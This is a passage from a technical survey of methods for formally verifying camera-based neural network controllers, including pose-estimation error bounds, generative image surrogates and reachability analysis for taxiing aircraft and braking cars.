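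For a range of joint angles, an existing tool, DeepG, bounds each part's colour and mask between two linear functions of that part's position and angle. CROWN then carries these bounds through the blending formula, the controller and the dynamics. Because the bounds remain functions of the part's movement, they keep some of the relationship between pixels that a box, which gives each pixel a separate fixed range, loses.

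The controllers read colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. At that size, bounding the image took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The computed reachable sets stayed useful for several time steps and then loosened, fastest for Acrobot's lower arm. For Acrobot, the largest images gave looser sets than smaller ones. Estornell and colleagues can't tell whether this is because large images are harder to bound or because the controllers trained on them behave more erratically.

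This works because a cartoon of two rods on a plain background is easy to separate into its parts. For a photograph of a street, somebody would have to separate every car from the rest of the image and specify how its appearance changes as it moves.

### An estimator designed around its target

All these methods start with a finished network, whereas Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) start with the geometry in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*. They build an exact image model of one flat object, such as a traffic sign or a set of runway markings, and use images from that model to train a network that estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation). The same procedure also produces a limit on the network's error.

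They assume that the object has a known shape made of polygons, the camera is calibrated, the whole object is in view and the image is black and white. Poses that produce the same image must also lie within a small distance δ of one another. A sign that looks the same after a 120° turn violates this condition, so they restrict the range of angles to exclude such turns.

They then test the network at every pose on a grid with spacing η. If ε is the largest error on the grid, their theorem states that

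error at any pose ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

where L₁ limits how much the picture changes when the camera moves and L₂ limits how much the estimate changes when the picture does. The argument is short. Every pose lies within η of a grid pose, where the error is at most ε. Moving from the grid pose to the actual one changes the picture by at most L₁η and the estimate by at most L₁L₂η, while the true pose itself changes by η. The δ term allows for poses that the camera can't tell apart.

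For a slow-vehicle sign, with a 50 mm grid and δ taken as 0, this gives 50 × (1 × 0.165 + 1) + 375 = 434 mm.

| Target | Distance from camera | Largest error on the grid | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-vehicle sign, 36 × 41 cm | 0.35–1.5 m | 375 mm and 16.0° | 434 mm and 21.8° |
| Model runway markings, 30 × 10 cm | 1.2–4 m | 1,963 mm and 24.5° | 2,033 mm and 31.5° |

A limit of two metres is not much use when the object is at most four metres away. Most of that limit comes from the network's worst error, and the theorem adds little to it. The network's median errors are much smaller, at 57 mm for the sign and 128 mm for the runway markings. A classical geometric solver had a median error of 3.7 mm on the sign, but it found a usable pose in only 84% of cases, and its orientation error in those cases reached 66°.

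The theorem also has a gap. It measures the change in a picture by the square root of the number of pixels that differ, and Santa Cruz and colleagues set L₁ = 1, so a movement of 1 mm may change at most one pixel. But a black-and-white pixel flips all at once, and at some positions an arbitrarily small movement flips it, so no finite L₁ can bound the change. The synthetic test poses came from the same grid, so those tests don't check the poses in between either.

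The error may have only a small effect. By a rough count, moving the camera 5 cm sideways at a distance of 1 m flips about 10,000 of the sign's pixels, whereas L₁ = 1 allows 2,500. Individual pixels affect the network's output so little that the difference would add less than a centimetre to the limit at that distance, but the corrected proof still has to be written.

The same weak reaction gives the network some tolerance for bad images. The theorem's version for noise adds L₂ times the square root of the number of wrong pixels. For the sign, 10,000 wrong pixels anywhere in the image would add another 17 mm.

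Santa Cruz and colleagues also used an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel, to film the model runway markings among other objects. They recorded 1,320 frames and show twelve, in which the errors are within the limits.

### Does anyone know the scene that well?

Every proof in this section is about a described scene, and it applies to a real place only as far as the description is accurate. Runways are a favourable case because their markings follow published standards. The description must be more accurate for nearby objects than for distant ones. One pixel of the 640 × 480 camera from the start of this section covers 1.9 m at a distance of 1,000 m, so a runway corner that is 10 cm out of place moves by a twentieth of a pixel in the image. At 5 m, a pixel covers 9 mm, so a taxiway line painted 5 cm out of place shifts by five pixels. A camera mount bent by a tenth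 of a degree shifts the whole image by nearly a pixel at any distance.

Image-invariant regions cannot tolerate such errors, since they depend on images being identical. Methods that work with ranges can include some of them. Abstract rendering accepts a range of camera angles, and Li and colleagues also let the scene vary. In separate trials, they varied the redness, position (by up to a metre) and transparency of two trees. They suggest using this for moving objects and fading materials. The scene then needs to be known only within limits, but someone still has to list every object and choose those limits. The proof does not cover objects missing from the list, such as an unexpected fuel truck.

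The 2026 pose estimator needs a description of only the target, so unlisted objects are less of a problem for it. It masks out every pixel where the target could not appear for a given small range of poses. Anything unexpected in the remaining pixels counts as noise, and the guarantee holds as long as the number of wrong pixels stays within a set limit. A little worn paint might stay within that limit, but Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large object in front of the target, or a change in the light over the whole scene, exceeds it.

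Glare from a low sun is therefore outside their guarantee. The triangle scenes, where each corner has one fixed colour, also leave it out. A pinhole camera has no lens, so the formula omits blur, distortion, flare and dirt on the glass. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledged in 2022 that their landing model could not include image noise, and planned to add uncertainty about the camera and its surroundings. None of these methods models rain, which changes the road's reflections as well as the view through the lens.

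Habeeb and colleagues defend synthetic scenes by citing an experiment by Fremont and colleagues on a real test track. Of the behaviours that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe ones stayed safe. These results are good support for using simulation to find faults, but weaker support for a proof, because about one in fifteen of the behaviours that were safe in simulation did not stay safe. Estornell and colleagues accept that their method would need separate guarantees to cover the sim-to-real gap.

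Santa Cruz and Shoukry's better argument for geometry is that the alternatives replace the camera with models checked only on samples. An engineer can at least list what a pinhole model omits. An image generator trained on photographs can reproduce tyre marks and wet tarmac without a formula for either, but its omissions are much harder to identify.

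## Can a trained image generator replace the camera?

A trained image generator is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. If the list includes the aircraft's position and heading, the generator can replace the camera during verification, and engineers call such a replacement a surrogate. The network learns from example images how the runway looks from each position, so nobody has to write down the geometry of the scene.

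In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a surrogate to prove that the taxiing aircraft stays on its runway from a large range of starting states. Let G(s, z) be the generated image, where s is the state and z stands for latent variables, which are extra inputs for whatever the state doesn't determine. Let K(x) be the steering angle that the taxiing network and the steering law together give for an image x. The generator's images have the same 8 × 16 pixels that the taxiing network reads, so the two fit together into one network:

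steering angle = K(G(s, z))

The joined network has four inputs (p, θ and two latent variables), whereas the controller alone has 128. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues count seven layers in the joined network. A verifier can start from a lower and an upper bound on each of the four inputs and treat the pixels as intermediate values, like those of any other layer.

### Training the generator

Katz and colleagues trained a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN, which is a pair of networks with opposite training goals. The generator receives a state and random latent variables and produces an image. The discriminator receives an image and a state, and outputs the probability D that this is a real image from that state. Its training pushes D up on real images and down on generated ones. The generator's training lowers the average of

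log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))

which pushes D up on generated images. As the discriminator gets better at detecting flaws, the generator has to remove them. Both networks receive the state, so a flawless runway seen from the wrong position still gets a low D. But nothing in the formula requires the generator to cover every real image. One convincing image per state would satisfy it.

The real images were 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator, taken up to 11 m from the centre line and up to 30° off its direction, along a single 200 m stretch of runway. At a fixed p and θ, the picture still depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is, because the centre line is dashed and either a dash or a gap may be in view. The two latent variables were meant to capture this variation. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

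Katz and colleagues' first generator was a convolutional network with 2.76 million parameters, by Akinwande and colleagues' count. Most verifiers can't handle that kind of network, so Katz and colleagues distilled it by training a smaller network to reproduce its images. The smaller network has four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and about 232,000 parameters. Its training reduced the pixel difference between the two networks' images, with a small bonus for a high D. The proof therefore uses images from a network that approximates the first generator, which itself approximates a simulator.

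The latent variables ranged from −1 to 1 during training. After a first round of verification, Katz and colleagues noticed that images near those limits often had visible artefacts, so they cut the range to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the latent square and made the proof easier, since the controller had fewer images to handle. They checked that the generator still matched the training images about as well as before. Without such a check, the cut could have removed rare but real images, undetected by the proof.

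### What the taxiing proof covers

The rest of the proof uses the method of cells on the same 16,384-cell grid. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles, to within 0.0001, over every state in the cell and every allowed latent value. Sine and tangent both increase over the relevant angles, so putting these limits into the dynamics gives the rectangle that determines which cells the system can enter next.

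An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway provably stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. Katz and colleagues show the safe region as a map and don't give a single limit for the heading. The analysis is inconclusive for cells near the runway's edges where the aircraft points outward, and many of these starting states are probably unsafe.

If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10°, the computed reachable set also converges. It shrinks for 16 seconds and then stops changing, leaving a small invariant region around the centre line.

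The aircraft can still leave the runway during those 16 seconds. In the earlier example, the aircraft is 10 cm inside the edge with its nose pointing 10° outward. Even with perfect estimates, it rolls about 27 cm past the edge before it turns back. It therefore satisfies the convergence property but violates the property that it stays on the runway.

Both results hold for the images in

{ G(s, z) : s in the cell, z₁ and z₂ between −0.8 and 0.8 }

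and the latent variables may change from one picture to the next. The set that matters for a real aircraft is { I(s, e) }, the images its camera can take. Cai and colleagues describe the same exchange for a braking car. The requirement about all images with a car 5 metres ahead becomes a requirement about all images that one particular cGAN can produce for that distance. They add that safety with the cGAN doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

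The proof would carry over to the real camera if the generator could produce every image the camera takes. But a real image will almost never match a generated one exactly, because at a fixed state the generator has only two latent variables, so its images form a surface of at most two dimensions in a 128-dimensional space.

A weaker condition is enough. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that the camera affects the loop only through the controller, so a surrogate has to match it only in what the controller responds to. For the taxiing proof, it would be enough if the steering angle for every real image from a cell fell within the range computed from the generated images. Katz and colleagues give some evidence for this, from samples only. The network's estimates were about equally noisy on simulator and generated images, and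 simulated runs from nine starting positions looked alike with both.

It is also unclear which conditions the proof covers. Akinwande and colleagues object that a cGAN's latent variables have no direct physical meaning. An engineer therefore can't compare a range of latent values, such as "z between −0.8 and 0.8", with an operational design domain that lists dusk and wet tarmac.

### How close are the generated images?

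To measure how much of the real variety the generator captures, Katz and colleagues computed, for each training image xᵢ taken at state sᵢ, the distance to the nearest generated image:

rᵢ = the smallest value of ‖xᵢ − G(sᵢ, z)‖ over all allowed z

The bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, as does changing all 128 pixels by 0.088. A generator's recall is the fraction of training images whose distance is below a chosen limit.

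This metric exposed mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a small part of the real variety. Katz and colleagues had also tried training a small generator directly against the finished discriminator. That generator seemed to produce only views of the gaps between the dashes. Its distances were clearly larger than those of the distilled generator, and in its worst case large parts of a dash were missing. In the distilled generator's worst case, the runway's edge line was only at a slightly wrong angle.

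A collapsed generator produces fewer distinct images for each cell, which narrows the range of steering angles and can make the proof count too many cells as safe. Recall is a useful check because it penalises missing images. It doesn't penalise unrealistic ones, but those can only cause false alarms.

However, Katz and colleagues measured recall on the same 10,000 images they used to train the generator. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) define nearly the same measure, which they call the "necessary subset" property, and note that it can also be computed on test images. That would show whether a generator has merely memorised its training images.

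For the runway, memorisation doesn't seem to be the main problem. Akinwande and colleagues retrained the large generator on about 8,000 of the images and tested it on 1,002 others. The root-mean-square error was 0.0414 per pixel, which corresponds to a distance of 0.47. On the same test, the distance was 0.46 for the original small generator, which had learned from a network trained on all the images. Both distances use the middle of the latent range, so the nearest generated image is usually closer. But all the test images come from the same 200 m in the same simulator, so the test doesn't measure how far a picture of that runway in the rain would be from anything the generator produces.

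### From distance to steering

Suppose that engineers did know a distance r such that every camera image lies within r of some generated image for the same state. To use this in a proof, they would need to know how much the steering angle can differ between the two images. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs:

|K(x) − K(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

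The camera image then changes the steering angle by at most L·r. Engineers could widen every cell's steering range by L·r on each side, follow the arrows between cells again, and get a proof that covers the camera.

Whether this works depends on the size of L. Katz and colleagues don't report it for the taxiing controller, but we can calculate a lower limit. With the nose straight ahead, an accurate controller steers 7.4° one way at one edge of the runway and 7.4° the other way at the other edge, a difference of 14.8°. Two images of 128 pixels with values from 0 to 1 can be at most √128 ≈ 11.3 apart. So L is at least 14.8 / 11.3 ≈ 1.3 degrees per unit, and surely larger, since two pictures of the same runway are much less than 11.3 apart.

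The table uses r = 0.46 as an illustration. If the steering error is constant, the aircraft settles L·r / 0.74 from the centre line, where the position term of the steering law cancels the error.

| L, in degrees per unit | Largest steering error L·r | Where the aircraft settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.6° | 0.8 m from the centre line |
| 5 | 2.3° | 3.1 m |
| 16 | 7.4° | 10 m, on the runway's edge |
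| 100 | 46° | far off the runway |

With an L of 5, the widened ranges might still allow a proof. With an L of 16 or more, the bound allows a steering error that cancels the whole correction at the edge, and the analysis can't prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from any start. The real limit on L is even lower, because errors that change sign can push the aircraft further than a constant error. Julian and colleagues found such a case when they searched for failures with pixel changes of up to 0.035. Steering always to the same side didn't push the aircraft off the taxiway, but a swing to the right followed by a sharp turn to the left did.

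The experiments also suggest that the problem is real for this kind of controller. The changes of 0.028 per pixel that caused a failure give a distance of at most 0.32, which is less than the 0.46 in the table. The experiments used an earlier steering rule, so the figures don't transfer exactly. When the verifier's worst-case changes were replaced with the most harmful of 5,000 random ones at each step, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centre line, even with the larger limit of 0.035. Two images at the same distance can therefore have very different effects, depending on which pixels differ.

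A generator's errors may well affect pixels that matter, though the errors are neither random nor deliberately harmful. In the failures Julian and colleagues examined, the altered images had darkened edge lines, which suggests the network relies on those lines. The distilled generator's worst error was in the angle of an edge line.

One remedy is to build a controller with a small L from the start. *LipKernel* (2024) belongs to a line of research on networks whose structure keeps L below a chosen limit. A small L would make the bound L·r more useful, but we would still need to find r. It has to hold for every image the camera can take, and recall gives distances only for collected images.

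### Autoencoders

The decoder of a trained variational autoencoder can also serve as the generator. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network compresses each image to a few latent variables, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, and keeps the distribution of the latent variables close to a simple one, such as a bell curve.

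This training penalises every image that the decoder rebuilds badly, so it discourages omissions more directly than a discriminator does. Wong and Kolter prove that if a conditional autoencoder's training score for an image is good enough, some point in a limited part of the latent space produces a close match to that image. The error bound depends on that image's score, so the autoencoder still has to be tested on new images.

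Mirman, Gehr and Vechev proved properties of generated images before the taxiing study, in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020). They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then decoded the points on the straight line between the two codes. The decoded images show the head turning from one side to the other. A second network detected 40 attributes, such as baldness, which shouldn't depend on the angle of the head. Mirman and colleagues proved that the second network's answer stayed the same along the whole line for 32 of these attributes.

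Standard verifiers failed at this task because the sets they compute also contain mixtures of the images, here a double exposure of two heads. Mirman and colleagues followed the line through the network. Each layer of ReLUs can bend the line into more straight pieces, and when there were too many, Mirman and colleagues merged short neighbouring pieces into boxes. The proof covers one line and one photograph and does not include a control loop.

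Also in 2020, Byun and Rayadurgam's *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* proposed basing testing and monitoring on a manifold, the low-dimensional set of images that an autoencoder learns. In one experiment, they generated about 300,000 handwritten digits and found 1,000 that a classifier seemed to misread. After inspecting these by eye, they kept only 663. The generator was at fault in the other 337, which were either too unclear for a person to read or showed a different digit from the one requested.

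Byun and Rayadurgam also built a monitor for a prototype taxiing system, which scores each camera image by how typical its latent variables are. The score roughly followed how common each situation was in the training data. Such a monitor could warn a pilot that the current image is unlike the images used in a proof, although a score in the typical range does not guarantee correct steering. They left open whether autoencoders are suitable for formal verification.

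Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a trained image generator for verification. Their autoencoder compresses 80 × 64 grey images from the driving simulator CARLA to eight latent variables. They grouped the images by steering command, such as those that call for a right turn, and drew up to about 1,000 latent points per group. The input set was the smallest convex shape containing these points, slightly enlarged. For the right-turn group, the verifier α,β-CROWN then checked whether the controller steers right on the image decoded from every point in that shape.

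Parameshwaran and Wang tested two controllers on five such properties. On clean images, α,β-CROWN proved all ten cases, each in less than a second. They then retrained the autoencoder with brighter, darker and blurred images. The larger controller, ResNet18, satisfied all five properties with brightness changes of up to 40% and failed two at 50%. The smaller one, NvidiaNet, failed one property at 20%.

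These proofs apply mostly to typical images. Parameshwaran and Wang kept only latent points within two standard deviations of the group's mean. For a bell curve, that range includes 95% of the points in one dimension but only about 14% in eight dimensions with equal spread in each. They also assume that rebuilding an image barely changes the controller's output, with a target of about 1%. Steering is the right basis for comparing the images, but the limit comes from measurements on the available data.

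Another problem is that their formal definition groups images by the controller's own output, so an image on which the controller wrongly steers left would count as a left-turn image. Elsewhere they describe the labels as the steering commands that CARLA's autopilot recorded, which would avoid this circularity.

Unlike the taxiing generator, the decoder doesn't take the vehicle's state as an input. A shape in its latent space represents "images that call for a right turn" but doesn't specify where the car is, so it can't be linked directly to the dynamics. Parameshwaran and Wang left verification of the closed loop to future work.

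## How much can be proved with generated images?

The taxiing proof succeeded on a fairly easy example. The images have only 128 pixels, and the steering pulls the aircraft back to the centre line strongly enough to offset many of the unreachable states that the analysis adds. On other systems, the same method can fail to prove any state safe, even when most states are safe. Cai and colleagues identified two sources of these unreachable states and found a way to reduce each.

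### One-step and multi-step error

One-step error arises within a single pass through the loop. The original method bounds the steering angle for a whole cell before it applies the dynamics, so it can pair an aircraft at one edge of the cell with an angle that the controller would choose only at the other edge. The resulting rectangles, like the one we calculated earlier, consist mostly of states the aircraft can't reach.

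Multi-step error arises between one turn and the next, when the method rounds each rectangle outward to whole cells.

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues add the dynamics to the joined network, which they call composition. With G for the generator and K for the controller, as before, the verifier now bounds

next state = f(s, K(G(s, z)))

directly as a function of s and z, instead of bounding the steering angle first. It can then keep track of which steering angle goes with which state.

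For the aircraft, Cai and colleagues first added the dynamics to the network as an extra layer and ran α,β-CROWN on the combined network. The verifier's bounds became infinite because the dynamics contain tan φ, which goes to infinity at 90°, and its first rough range for φ extended past that angle. They then used nnenum, a verifier that computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network in pieces and keeps each piece's relation to the inputs. On each piece, they replaced the sine and tangent with straight lines and added an allowance for the largest error this could cause. This method works only for moderately small networks made entirely of ReLUs.

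To reduce multi-step error, they connect two or more copies of the composed network end to end, each with its own latent variables, and round to cells only after the last copy. They call this unrolling. (They still check the states in between.)

Starting from a single cell, the original method marks 18 cells as reachable after one second and 55 after two. Composition lowers these counts to 13 and 40, and unrolling two steps lowers the second count to 25. If the aircraft can start anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the reachable set settles at 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition and 240 with two steps unrolled. All three sets contain every state the aircraft can be in by then, so at least 421 of the original 661 cells contain no state it can be in.

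The extra accuracy takes a lot of computing time. Cai and colleagues report 51 hours for composition alone and 3,955 hours, or more than five months on one machine, with two steps unrolled. It doesn't change the verdict in this example, since all three sets settle around the centre line, but it does in harder variants. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, and starts within 9 m of the centre line, only the two-step method proves that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method fails and both new ones succeed.

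### Braking for a stopped car

Cai and colleagues' second example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and has to stop before hitting it. The state consists of the distance d, up to 60 m, and the speed v, up to 30 m/s. Every 0.05 s,

next d = d − 0.05 v

next v = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

where u is the brake command, from 0 for no braking to 1 for full braking. One network estimates the distance from a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, and another chooses u from that estimate and the true speed. Akinwande and colleagues read the two constants, in m/s², from the released model. Cai and colleagues print them as 0.0042 and 0.009, which are the same quantities expressed as a change per step in units of 30 m/s.

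The grid has 100 × 100 cells, each spanning 60 cm and 0.3 m/s. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from each cell to find unsafe ones, then tried to prove the others safe. They repeated the analysis with slower controllers.

| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
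| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

(One table in the paper's appendix swaps the 5 Hz and 20 Hz labels. The main text agrees with the order here.)

At 20 Hz, the one-step method can't prove safety even for the safest cell, where the car is about 60 m from the stopped vehicle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s. The car covers at most 1.5 cm in each 0.05 s step, but that is enough to touch the next cell, and rounding adds that cell's full 60 cm. Without braking, the car loses only 0.13 m/s per step, less than half the height of a cell, so rounding restores the lost speed. After 99 such steps the computed set reaches the stopped vehicle, although the modelled car would have stopped within 3 cm.

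Slowing the controller down raises the number of unsafe cells slightly, by 1.7% at 10 Hz and 4.4% at 5 Hz. But the car also moves and slows down more between roundings, so rounding undoes less of the change. The time between roundings seems to explain nearly all the differences in the table. Two steps at 20 Hz and one step at 10 Hz both cover 0.1 s, and they give 384 and 390 proved cells. Two steps at 10 Hz and one at 5 Hz both cover 0.2 s, and they give 2,892 and 2,859.

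A proof for a car whose controller runs at 10 Hz does not cover the same car at 20 Hz, so an engineer who slows the controller down to get a proof has to deploy the slower controller.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same pattern for the taxiing aircraft. In their fixed-frequency analysis, they found 90% of cells safe at 1 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz. To model a controller that steers continuously, they then replaced the network near each cell with a linear function plus an error allowance, and found 84% of cells safe. This result is a proof only if a verifier confirms that the network stays within the allowance. The verifiers ran out of time or crashed on about 80% of the cells, even though one had up to 12 hours per cell.

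### How much depends on the camera?

The braking example is easier than it looks, because the network's reading of the image can decide the outcome in only about 2,900 of the 10,000 cells. Even with no braking, the modelled car slows by 2.53 m/s every second, so from speed v it rolls about v²/5.06 metres before it stops, or about 20 m from 10 m/s. By our count, the car has this much room in about 3,780 cells, which are safe whatever brake command the network gives. In about 3,300 others, even full braking comes too late from at least one state in the cell.

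At 20 Hz, the three-step method proved fewer cells than a simple calculation that ignores the camera. At 10 Hz and 5 Hz, it proved about 2,000 more cells than the calculation did, so those results do provide some information about the network.

The images also hardly vary. In Cai and colleagues' appendix, the generator's four latent variables come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the proof covers only values from −0.01 to 0.01 for each variable. All four fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws. A wider range would cover more images but make the proof harder. Two research groups have responded to this trade-off in opposite ways.

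### A surrogate without latent variables

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Yuang Geng and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) removes the latent variables. Geng and colleagues argue that a latent variable without physical meaning has no natural range, so engineers choose a wide one and the verifier has to handle images that the camera never produces. Their surrogate is a deterministic world model, a network that learns to predict what a system will observe and produces exactly one image for each state.

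They train the surrogate to match the controller's commands as well as the pixels. Its training reduces

image error + 0.1 × (command on the generated image − command on the real image)²

The image error also gives more weight to the pixels that influence the controller. Geng and colleagues find these pixels by sliding a blank patch across each real image and recording how much the controller's command changes.

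They compared this surrogate with a generator that has two latent variables. In each test, the verifier computed the lowest and highest safety margins possible for any run from a small set of starting points. The table gives the average gap between these two margins, which should be small, and the average error in the controller's command.

| Example | Margin range, with latents | Margin range, without | Command error, with latents | Command error, without |
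|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.963 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.014 |
| Car climbing a hill | 0.322 | 0.173 | 0.311 | 0.018 |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Braking car | 1.832 | 0.477 | 0.123 | 0.025 |

Most of the narrowing comes from removing the latent variables. For the pole, the range falls to 0.015 even without the command term in training. That term matters more for accuracy, reducing the command error for the hill-climbing car from 0.248 to 0.018.

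The comparison favours the deterministic model because three of the four examples are simple drawings in which the state determines the picture almost completely. On the runway, either a dash of the centre line or a gap may be in view at the same state. A surrogate with one image per state must draw one or blend the two, and the proof doesn't cover what the surrogate leaves out. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in light.

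They also looked for a better way to divide the starting states. The pole on its cart has four state variables, so halving a cell along every dimension produces 16 smaller cells, each needing its own analysis. Their rule halves the cell along only one dimension. For each dimension, it simulates one run from the centre of each half and adds up how much the controller's commands differ between the two runs. It then halves the cell along the dimension with the largest total.

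The pole had to stay within 12° of upright for 20 steps (0.4 seconds). After 800 seconds of computing, halving every dimension left 21.88% of the starting states undecided, while the new rule left 8.18%. The difference comes largely from the cart's speed, which hardly affects whether the pole stays up and doesn't show in the current picture, but changes where the cart appears in later ones. A rule based only on the safety margin rarely cut along that dimension and left 63% undecided. On a braking problem with four variables, the new rule still left 56% undecided.

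Geng's laboratory announced the first version of the paper in Safe Autonomous Systems' *New preprint*, writing that it had transferred guarantees from the deterministic model to the real image-based system. The revised paper proves guarantees only for the surrogate and leaves this transfer to future work.

### Sunlight as a latent variable

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but tie them to physical quantities. In their colour version of the braking example, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. An engineer can compare that range directly with an operational design domain.

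Their surrogate, a stochastic world model, first turns the state into a coarse 4 × 4 grid of features. Three further stages each double the resolution, up to 32 × 32. The sun's height enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each layer h of the picture:

new h = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

γ and β are linear functions of z, and the model applies the same operation again to the final colours. Both functions start at zero, so training begins with a model that depends only on the state. The design makes the scene's geometry depend on the state and its appearance depend on the light. It works better for changes in brightness and tint than it would for adding a pedestrian, because rescaling a layer can't add one.

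Standard verifiers can bound all the operations, and the colour model has only 28,591 parameters. Akinwande and colleagues trained it in about 30 seconds on pictures from the CARLA simulator. Unlike the earlier generators, it learns from pictures that are each paired with a known state and sun height, so it needs no discriminator.

They tested several surrogates on images they had not used to train their own models. The pixel error is a root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical images.

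| Example | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original small generator | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Larger world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | Cai and colleagues' generator | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
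| Braking, colour | Cai and colleagues' generator | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The taxiing results are more convincing, because the original generator had in effect been trained on the test images and still did worse. For braking, Akinwande and colleagues rendered new pictures, and nobody outside Cai's group knows which pictures the older generators were trained on. The colour world model also receives the true height of the sun for each test picture, while the generator's latent variables stay at the middle of their range. The world models are also trained partly to maximise structural similarity. Even the best braking model is far from exact, with an error of 0.118, or about 30 brightness levels out of 255.

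### Deciding every braking cell

To verify the braking car at 20 Hz, Akinwande and colleagues apply a sequence of analyses to each cell, using each analysis only on what the previous one left unresolved.

Falsification comes first because it takes little compute. It simulates thousands of runs with random starts and latent values, and marks the cell unsafe if any run ends in a collision. Forward analysis then carries limits on distance and speed from step to step, without rounding to the grid. It succeeds if the upper limit on speed reaches zero while the lower limit on distance is still positive. If the limits are too loose, the procedure tightens the verifier's approximations and splits the cell into up to 36 parts (144 for three cells in the grey-image version). Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps, as Cai and colleagues do. Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes which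 states could lead to it, then checks that the forward limits exclude them all.

This sequence decided all 10,000 cells on Cai and colleagues' grey-image generator, which has a narrow latent range. It proved 6,536 safe and found 3,464 unsafe. Of the 3,868 cells that the earlier method had left open, it proved 3,867 safe and found one unsafe. The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor.

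Backward analysis proved 3,774 of the safe cells, forward analysis 2,208, the tightening and splitting 551, and symbolic analysis only three. The backward analysis total nearly equals the 3,780 or so cells that are safe under any brake command. If these are the same cells, the other 2,760 or so proofs depend on the network's output from the images. Backward analysis also accounts for all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved at 20 Hz, which suggests that those earlier proofs did not depend on the camera.

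The procedure decided over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours on colour images, with the sun-height model as the surrogate. It proved 4,677 safe and found 3,498 unsafe. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. The proofs are sound but stricter than necessary, because they allow the sun to jump from the horizon to overhead between two images.

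The colour result uses a convolutional network to estimate the distance, instead of the attention network in Cai and colleagues' benchmark. Attention layers are much harder to bound. A direct comparison measured how many cells could be proved for each network in 10 GPU-hours.

| Network that estimates the distance | Parameters | Cells proved | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
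| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network was the hardest to verify. Cai and colleagues had found a similar difference at 10 Hz, where verifying a colour system with attention layers took 3,609 GPU-hours with three steps unrolled, compared with 374 for the grey convolutional one. They proved nearly the same number of cells for both, 5,707 and 5,739. At 20 Hz, their colour generator produces a problem too large for the memory of the H100 processor that Akinwande and colleagues used.

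Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that their bounds account for rounding inside the verification software. The larger gap is that they measured the surrogate's accuracy on simulated pictures, but no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera, or even to the simulator. The deterministic model and Cai and colleagues' generators also lack such a guarantee.

### Sampled starts, all latent values

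Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state what such a connection would have to be. They assume that for every state s and environment e, some allowed latent value z satisfies

‖I(s, e) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

This is the same distance as r in the previous section. If the assumption holds and the verifier checks every image within ε of a generated one, the reachable set it computes also contains every state the real system can reach.

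Their method, which they first described in 2025, gives up on proving every starting state safe. They draw N starting states at random and try to prove each one safe for K steps, for all latent values at every step. If V of them pass, then

probability that a new start is safe ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

with confidence 1 − δ. They call this semi-probabilistic because it is statistical about where the vehicle starts but covers the worst case for what the camera sees. Their reason for treating the two differently is that engineers can collect typical starting states from driving data, whereas nobody knows how to sample all the ways a scene can look.

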